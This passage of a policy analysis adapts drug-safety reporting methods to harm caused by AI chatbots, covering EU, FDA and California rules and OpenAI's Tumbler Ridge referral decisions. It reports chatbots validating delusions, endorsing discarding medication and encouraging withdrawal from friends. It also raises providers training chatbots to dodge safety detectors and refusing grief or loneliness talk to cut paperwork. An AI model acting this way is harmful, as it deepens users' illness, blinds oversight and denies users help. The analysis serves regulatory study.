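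Under-reporting affects the PRR more when people leave some kinds of problem unreported more often than others, as they probably do. A user who has read about "AI psychosis" is more likely to connect a relative's delusions with a chatbot than with a diary app, and this alone could produce a high ratio.

Publicity can also increase reports very quickly. In 2007, the maker of a thyroid medicine sold in New Zealand changed the tablet's appearance and inactive ingredients. The drug had received 14 reports of side effects in 30 years, but received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months, amid heavy media coverage (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009, *Thyroxine*). Tests found that the active ingredient was the same. Some patients may have had real trouble with the new tablets, but that is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

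The European Medicines Agency lists other causes of misleading surges, including a product's launch, new uses, duplicate reports and clusters of published case reports. All of these could affect a database of chatbot harm reports. A regulator could look for surges that don't follow a news story, and check when the harm began as well as when someone reported it. If most of the reports in a surge described harm from a year earlier, publicity would be a more likely explanation than a recent rise in harm.

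### Grading whether a drug caused one person's illness

After a statistical signal appears, reviewers read individual cases and judge how likely the drug is to have caused the harm. The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre use categories that include "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". A case is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but another illness or drug could also explain what happened. For "probable", other explanations must be unlikely and the patient's improvement must be consistent with stopping the drug.

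The Naranjo scale, which Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, covers similar considerations in ten questions, giving a total score from −4 to 13. A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The case of the student in Østergaard's report, who became manic after eight weeks of intensive ChatGPT use, shows how the main criteria would apply to a chatbot.

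The mania followed the heavy use, which earns 2 points for timing. But his heavy use may have been an early symptom of the mania. With a drug, the first dose usually has a clear date, and the later illness didn't cause the patient to take it. Timing would be even harder to judge in Maya's case, because nobody could say which day her withdrawal began.

**Improvement after stopping** earns 1 point. The student recovered, but he also received hospital care, and episodes of mania normally end eventually, so a careful reviewer would probably give no point.

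**Return on resuming.** If the illness came back when he resumed intensive use, he would score 2 points. This is often the most persuasive evidence in drug cases, but a doctor couldn't ethically ask him to try it. If he went back to the chatbot on his own and relapsed, the relapse might have started before he went back. He might also be using a different model by then, which would not be the same exposure.

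**Other causes.** Ruling out other causes adds 2 points, and finding one subtracts 1. His doctors ruled out drugs and physical illness but not a spontaneous episode, so the safest answer is "unknown", which scores 0.

He would get 1 more point because doctors confirmed the illness, bringing his score to 3, or "possible". A reviewer satisfied that nothing else explained the mania would add 2 points, bringing it to 5, or "probable". The result therefore depends on a single judgement about an illness whose causes are often unclear.

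The scale also includes questions that make little sense for a chatbot, such as whether a blood test found a toxic amount of the drug. But a transcript offers evidence that drug reviewers never have. It can show whether the chatbot raised a particular delusional idea first or only agreed with one the user already held. A grading scale for chatbots would need a question about this.

### The painkiller whose harm appeared only in the total

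The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, shows why grading individual cases isn't enough. Heart attacks are common among older people, who often take painkillers, so a doctor whose patient had a heart attack would have had little reason to blame the tablets. Even a careful review would usually have rated the drug as only a "possible" cause.

An early trial with about 8,000 patients found heart attacks in 0.4% of those on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on another painkiller, naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so the difference might have come from naproxen preventing heart attacks rather than rofecoxib causing them. A trial that compares two chatbots, with no group that uses neither, has the same weakness.

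A later trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 people. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier and colleagues, 2005) reports that 46 people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 people per year. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

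The rofecoxib group had 46 events, compared with about 24 expected at the placebo rate, so the drug accounted for roughly 22 of them. The chance that it was responsible for any one patient's event was therefore about 48%. On that basis, a company applying the EU's draft AI guidance could have decided that none of the 46 cases was reportable, even though the drug had nearly doubled the rate.

### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

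A drug has a fixed dose, so researchers can check whether people who take more of it suffer more harm. Chatbot users choose how much they chat, so if heavier users suffer more harm, the chatting may be a cause of that harm or a symptom of it. The number of messages is also a poor measure of dose, since fifty replies about cooking are not equivalent to the fifty that supported Maya's withdrawal.

Chatbots also change much more often than drugs, whose active ingredients stay the same for years. A provider may update its chatbot several times within the three to six months that GHTF allows for detecting a slow increase. A ratio based on all past reports would change too slowly. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 old reports, of which 20 mention delusions, and receives 100 more in the month after an update, of which 10 do. The share for that month is 10%, but the share across all reports rises only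 from 2% to 2.7%. Regulators would need to analyse reports by model version, which users often don't know.

Chatbots also have no prescriber. A doctor who prescribes a drug can record the patient's condition beforehand, warn about side effects and notice when something goes wrong, but people usually start using a chatbot on their own, with no medical record of how they were before.

User numbers are also uncertain, since one account is not always one person. Even with accurate numbers, complaints can be divided by users or by hours of use, and the results can differ. If serious complaints rose from 1,000 to 1,500 a month while users grew from 800 million to 900 million, the rate per user would rise by a third. If the average user also spent a third more time chatting, the rate per hour wouldn't change. The rate per user seems the better measure here, because longer use may be part of the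 harm.

A further problem for a rule like Article 88 is that the largest chatbots have so many users that nearly every change would be statistically significant. If the share of users with signs of suicidal planning rose from 0.150% to 0.151% of 800 million, that would be 8,000 more people, far more than chance would explain. A regulator would therefore have to rely on the other half of the test, whether the rise is large enough to matter.

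In some ways, though, a chatbot provider is better placed than a drug company to detect this kind of harm. It has a record of every reply and can release an update to a random half of its users. Drug regulators came to rely on voluntary reports largely because they had no records this complete.

### The FDA and generative AI for mental health

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no specific rules yet for generative AI devices for mental health, though its Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to consider them. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page published by an app maker, reports that by late September 2026 the FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI-enabled devices included no generative AI product for a mental health condition.

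In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices generally and asked for public feedback (FDA, 2026). According to the law firm Covington (2026), the FDA would assess risk on two scales. One is how much the software does, from providing information to acting by itself. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on an incorrect output.

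The second scale works for a case like Daniel's, where the chatbot endorsed throwing away his medication in a single reply, but it works much less well for accumulated harm like Maya's, because there may be no incorrect output to assess.

The paper's section on monitoring after release is more promising. According to the law firm Katten, manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own version of it. This would help when a therapy app's behaviour changes because another company updated the model it runs on.

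None of this is binding. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the ideas would require new legal powers. The agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Any rules that follow would apply to medical devices, and under US law, whether a product is a medical device depends largely on its maker's intended use. A general assistant like the one Maya uses would probably fall outside the rules, even if many people use it for emotional support.

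## When should accumulated harm be reported as a serious incident?

A provider should report a death, a hospital admission or a similarly grave harm individually, as soon as it has good reason to think that its chatbot contributed. It should report risky patterns of conversation only as totals, because they are too common for a regulator to read one by one and probably most of them don't end in grave harm. It should separately report a rise in the rate of these patterns across all users if the rise is large enough to matter. No current law combines these three triggers for ordinary chatbots.

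| Trigger | Evidence needed | Delay | Likely errors | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known grave outcome in one person | News of the outcome, the chats, and some sign that they contributed | Often months after the harm | Misses most cases and favours those that reach the press or a court | Avoid finding out what happened to users |
| A trajectory that crosses a set pattern of risk | One user's scores over several weeks | Days or weeks, often before any grave harm | Includes many people who stay well and misses harm the detector can't recognise | Run a weak detector |
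| A rise in the rate across all users | A stable detector, a count of users and a baseline | One to three months after the rise begins | Confuses changes in the detector or the user base with changes in harm | Choose a flattering baseline |

### The three triggers at a provider with 50 million weekly users

At the global suicide rate, about 4,450 of this invented provider's users would die by suicide in a year even if its chatbot had no effect. Suppose families, journalists and lawyers tell the provider about 40 of these deaths, and the chats in 15 cases suggest the chatbot contributed. The provider would file 15 reports, few enough for a regulator to study each one closely. But the regulator couldn't tell from them how often the chatbot had contributed to the other 4,410 deaths. If the number of reports doubled the next year, the cause could be a worse model or a widely read newspaper series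 that brought more deaths to the provider's attention.

A trigger based on known outcomes also rewards providers for not looking for harm. If this provider surveyed its users and learned of 50 hospital admissions that the chatbot had probably contributed to, it would have 65 reports to file in total. A competitor that did no survey might file 15 and look safer. Regulators could reduce this advantage by requiring every large provider to run the same follow-up survey, and by publishing the number of people each provider surveyed beside its number of incidents.

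Suppose that 0.02% of a provider's 50 million users, or 10,000 people, meet a set pattern of risk, such as a cumulative sum of flags that stays above its alarm level for two weeks. If the provider reported each person individually and one in 100 later went into hospital, 9,900 of the reports would describe someone who didn't. A regulator that spent half an hour on each report would need 5,000 hours, or about three full-time staff for a year. If a tenth of the group were replaced every week, another 1,000 people would meet the pattern each week, or 52,000 a year from this provider alone.

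Reporting a total and checking a sample would take much less work. Clinicians could read the chats of 200 people chosen at random from the 10,000. If they found serious deterioration in 20, the provider could estimate that about 600 to 1,400 of the 10,000 were in the same condition. The regulator would learn the approximate size of the problem without receiving anyone's chats.

The provider could still lower its total by using a detector that misses half the cases. To prevent this, the regulator could give all providers the same hidden set of test conversations and publish each detector's sensitivity next to the total. It is harder to stop a provider from training its chatbot to avoid only what the detector recognises. For example, Maya's chatbot could learn to stop telling her that it enjoys their evenings, but still never suggest that she ring her friend.

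### When a rise is too small to matter

For the rate trigger, suppose that the provider's detector flags 4 in 10,000 users in a month, or 20,000 people, and flags 20,400 the next month. A simple test divides the change by the amount of random variation expected in the difference between two such counts:

z = (20,400 − 20,000) ÷ √(20,400 + 20,000) ≈ 1.99

A value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level, so a 2% rise counts as significant. The test assumes that chance is the only other source of variation, but exams, dark winters and news stories could easily move the count by 2%. A provider that tracked 20 separate signals would also see about one significant change in an average month, even if nothing had really changed.

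A reporting threshold therefore needs a minimum size of rise as well as a significance test. The minimum should depend on how much harm the rise implies. If one in 100 flagged users were admitted to hospital, a 2% rise would mean about 4 more admissions and a 20% rise about 40. A regulator might reasonably require a report when a rise reaches 20% and lasts two months, though no published evidence supports that exact figure.

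False alarms can hide a rise in real cases that is large enough to matter. If a third of the 20,000 flags are correct, there are about 6,700 real cases. A 30% increase in real cases would add 2,000 flags, but the total number of flags would rise by only 10% and stay below the threshold. Clinicians could detect the change by checking a sample of flags, because the share that are correct would have risen from 33% to 39%. They would need to check about 1,000 flags each month to detect this reliably, as 200 would be too few.

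Deaths create the opposite problem, because an increase that matters a great deal can be too small to distinguish from chance. A 2% rise in 4,450 suicides would be 89 more deaths, but chance alone can produce a difference of about 185 between one year and the next, so no test on yearly totals would detect the rise. A minimum size designed for common, mild signals should therefore not apply to deaths. The provider should report each death individually whenever it has evidence that the chatbot contributed.

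Growth in users can also hide a rise in the number flagged. If 10 million students joined for homework help and none were flagged, the provider would have 60 million users. The number of flagged people could rise by 15%, to 23,000, while the rate fell from 4 to 3.8 per 10,000. Reporting that number as well as the rate, and separating heavy users from light ones, would show the increase.

A rate that has been high since the chatbot's first day would never trigger a report, because it hasn't risen. Regulators would have to compare providers to find such a case, which again requires a common set of test conversations.

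### When is a company aware?

Under EU law, reporting deadlines run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a user's chats trigger more and more safety flags throughout March. In April, her sister emails customer support to say that the user is in hospital and believes someone is poisoning her. The chats show that the chatbot agreed with this belief for weeks. The safety team has the flags and customer support has the email, but nobody connects them until a lawyer writes in September.

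The flags in March showed only a risk, so they couldn't have started the reporting period for a serious incident. By April the company knew the outcome and could have found the relevant chats within a day. If the company counts as aware only once one employee has connected the outcome to the chats, the period starts in September, and the company benefits from keeping its safety and support teams apart.

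A better rule would give the company a fixed period, such as seven days, to check the chats after it receives credible news of a grave outcome. The time limit for reporting would start when that period ended, even if nobody had checked. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* takes a similar approach to critical infrastructure, where a provider that can't yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report anyway.

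It is less clear what the law should require when a company has only automated flags. If every flag counted as something the company knew, a company with a good detector would be treated as knowing about thousands of risky trajectories, and the easiest way to avoid this would be to switch the detector off. If flags never counted, a company could collect them and ignore them. The law could avoid both problems by requiring companies to run a detector and have a person review any account flagged above a set level. OpenAI couldn't have learned of Adam Raine's death from the hundreds of flags his family alleges, but they would have given it ample reason to have someone read his chats while he was alive.

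### How much must the chatbot have contributed?

A rule that covered only illnesses started by a chatbot would leave out many serious cases. These include most of the cases found at Vanderbilt, in which the chatbot seemed to have worsened existing symptoms.

The draft EU guidance is unclear about how likely it must be that the chatbot contributed to the harm. Its definition of a cause uses both "reasonably likely" and "more probable" without making clear whether they mean the same thing. A 30% chance that the harm would not have happened without the chatbot might meet the first standard but would not meet the second.

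A more practical test for accumulated harm is whether the chatbot's replies appear to have brought the harm on sooner, made it worse or made it last longer. For example, a woman with schizophrenia who has been stable for three years tells a chatbot that her neighbours may be listening to her. The chatbot agrees for several weeks, then suggests that her doctor may be involved. She stops going to her appointments and is in hospital a fortnight later. She was already ill when she started using the chatbot, but the log shows that it added her doctor to the delusion before she stopped seeing him. The provider should report this. If the chatbot had urged her to keep her appointments and she had relapsed anyway, the provider would have much less reason to report it.

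This test would produce some reports of harm that would have happened anyway. That is acceptable if a report only starts an inquiry. Companies may fear that plaintiffs will use their reports against them in court, so lawmakers could state that filing one is not an admission of fault.

A test of single cases would miss a small rise in a common illness no matter how low the standard is, because only a comparison of rates could reveal it.

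### One incident or many?

The number of incidents depends heavily on what counts as one incident. Suppose a chatbot supports one man's delusion in 900 replies over five months, and he is admitted to hospital twice. Twelve other users are admitted once each after the same model update. A regulator could count at least 900 harmful replies, 14 admissions, 13 people or one faulty update.

The most useful unit to count is one grave outcome in one person, with the whole trajectory as its history. Counting replies would make a chatbot look worse than one that did the same damage in fewer replies, and counting causes would give an update that put 13 people in hospital the same weight as one that put a single person there. The man's second admission would be an addition to the first report if he had not recovered from the first, and a new incident if he had. A shared label could link all the cases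 to the update, so the regulator would see both the number of people affected and the suspected common cause.

A regulator might also want to treat many smaller harms, such as 5,000 withdrawals like Maya's, as one serious incident, but a report of a rising rate would describe them more accurately. The draft guidance gives some support for combining them. A footnote says that judgements of seriousness should generally consider "the scale and scope of the harm", and the OECD definition that it quotes covers harm to "groups of people". On that basis, the 5,000 withdrawals might qualify together. But the AI Act itself refers to "a person's health", and 5,000 people losing touch with their friends at different times and for partly different reasons are not one event in any ordinary sense.

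### The case for a low threshold

The European Commission's draft guidance contains the main argument for each side. It describes reporting as an early warning system that should let authorities identify harmful patterns. But in discussing breaches of fundamental rights, it defends limiting reports to serious incidents because authorities would otherwise receive information that needs no action.

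One reason to set a low threshold for reporting is that a report made only after a grave outcome comes too late to help the person who suffered it. Near misses can also provide information that deaths don't. For example, a man who tells a chatbot he has stopped taking his medication, and then rings his doctor the next morning, can explain what changed his mind.

Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, the sponsor of California's AB 1988, argues for acting as soon as a pattern appears. The State Assembly's analysis of the bill quotes the group as saying that timely human help can reduce the risk of harm, often within minutes. Under the version the Assembly's privacy committee considered in April 2026, a first crisis expression would trigger a warning, and a second within 72 hours would stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. From 2028, companies would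 also have to report to the state each year on these pauses, without identifying users.

Staffing the reviews would be demanding but feasible for a large company. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 75,000 people at the invented provider. If a third of them expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, there would be 25,000 pauses a week, or about 150 an hour. If each review took ten minutes, the provider would need about 25 reviewers on duty at all times. With fewer reviewers, people in crisis would wait longer, with a helpline number but no reply from the chatbot they had been confiding in.

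### The case for a high threshold

Reports of accumulated harm could overload authorities, depending on how long each one takes to review as well as how many there are. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, but a reviewer can often recognise abusive material from a single image. A report of a risky trajectory might require someone to read weeks of chats and still not know whether the person came to harm.

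The California Broadband & Video Association objects that AB 1988 covers too many products. It prefers a definition from New York law, which covers only software that is designed, marketed or optimised to simulate a lasting relationship, retains information from earlier chats, and asks unprompted questions about the user's feelings. This definition would exclude ordinary productivity tools, but it might also exclude ChatGPT, the chatbot named in most of the reports to the Human Line Project.

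OpenAI defends its caution about contacting police on privacy grounds. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company has to protect the privacy of the "vast majority" who use its products responsibly (O'Leary, 2026). Critics reply that totals can inform a regulator without identifying anyone, provided that small groups are left out.

A low threshold could also lead providers to end useful conversations. If every flagged chat meant a report, a provider could reduce its paperwork by refusing to discuss loneliness or grief. Akpinar and colleagues warn that suppressing such content outright can conceal how many flags were wrong and push users towards less restrictive platforms. The provider's figures would improve, but lonely people would lose conversations that help some of them. Regulators could discourage this by requiring providers to count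 the conversations they ended as well as the ones they flagged.

These objections are strong against sending a regulator an individual report on everyone who fits a pattern, but much weaker against publishing totals, which require no names and relatively few staff. Early warning mostly requires only totals, so a low threshold for counting cases can be combined with a high threshold for individual reports.

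### Tumbler Ridge and alerts to the police

A company alerts police, parents or a trusted contact about a user to prevent harm, so it has to identify the user and act within hours. It sends an incident report so that a regulator can learn what the product did, usually after the harm and often without needing the user's name. The threshold for an alert should be considerably higher than for an incident report, because a mistaken alert can bring armed police to someone's door, while a mistaken report wastes some staff time.

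The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 tested OpenAI's threshold for alerting police. Eight victims died, including five pupils, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). The case involves violence towards others rather than harm to a user, but it required the same kind of judgement about when a worrying history justifies action.

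In June 2025, eight months before the attack, OpenAI's automated system flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account. Staff then reviewed the account to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to contact police. They banned the account but did not contact police because, as O’Leary told the minister, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for detecting returning users had missed.

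O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months before her letter. Reviewers no longer need to see a target, a means and a time in the chats to judge a risk imminent, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that the company would refer the account to police under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems. The letter followed a warning from Canadian ministers that they would legislate if the company didn't act, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026).

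Some details of OpenAI's changes are hard to check. The company didn't answer a question about exactly when it had changed the criteria, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would also re-examine older flagged cases under the new criteria, but its spokesperson didn't specifically confirm this to BetaKit, according to *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

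The reason for the June 2025 decision is also disputed. Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert police, which the company denies (Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). If the allegation is true, the written threshold mattered less than who had the power to apply it. British Columbia's government is also suing OpenAI, and argues that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). It might have, but nobody can know now what the police would have done with the information.

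Requiring harm to be imminent suits emergencies better than harm that builds up slowly. A person may write about violence for months without mentioning a date, and reviewers could correctly conclude each time that nothing is about to happen. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that some risks become clear only over time or across conversations, and says that reviewers now consider patterns of behaviour. But the company still requires an "imminent and credible" risk before it contacts police.

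The case also shows a drawback of banning a user. The ban ended whatever the chatbot was contributing through that account, but it also ended OpenAI's record of how the person's thinking developed there, and the company failed to connect the second account with the first. A provider that responds to a worrying change in a user's thinking only by closing the account may lose track of that change.

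Hindsight makes a lower threshold look better than it may be, because we now know which account belonged to an attacker. To judge the new criteria fairly, we would need to know how many other people OpenAI would refer to the police under them, and how many of those people were dangerous. OpenAI made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), or roughly one for every 4.5 million weekly users, based on the 900 million it reported in February. It gave no earlier figure, so we can't tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals. It also didn't disclose how many referrals ended in an arrest or a charge.

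The public cases support different conclusions about when to report. A Korean news article, 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026), describes a 25-year-old Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, although his lawyer said he had never owned the guns he claimed to have. Anthropic also reported one of its users, a Florida woman, to police, and she now faces a felony charge (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026).

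A Brazilian farmer's case is more contested. Police accused him of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI's referral and denies guilt. According to Rijo, his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators couldn't see whether the chatbot had calmed or encouraged him. In an incident report to a regulator, those replies would be the most important evidence.

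A regulator could instead have used a June 2025 count of the accounts that OpenAI had banned over violence but decided not to refer to police. The count would not have named anyone and might have led someone to question the referral threshold before the attack. OpenAI plans to publish its Community Safety Report every six months, starting with the second half of 2026, but has not committed to including the number of accounts it bans.
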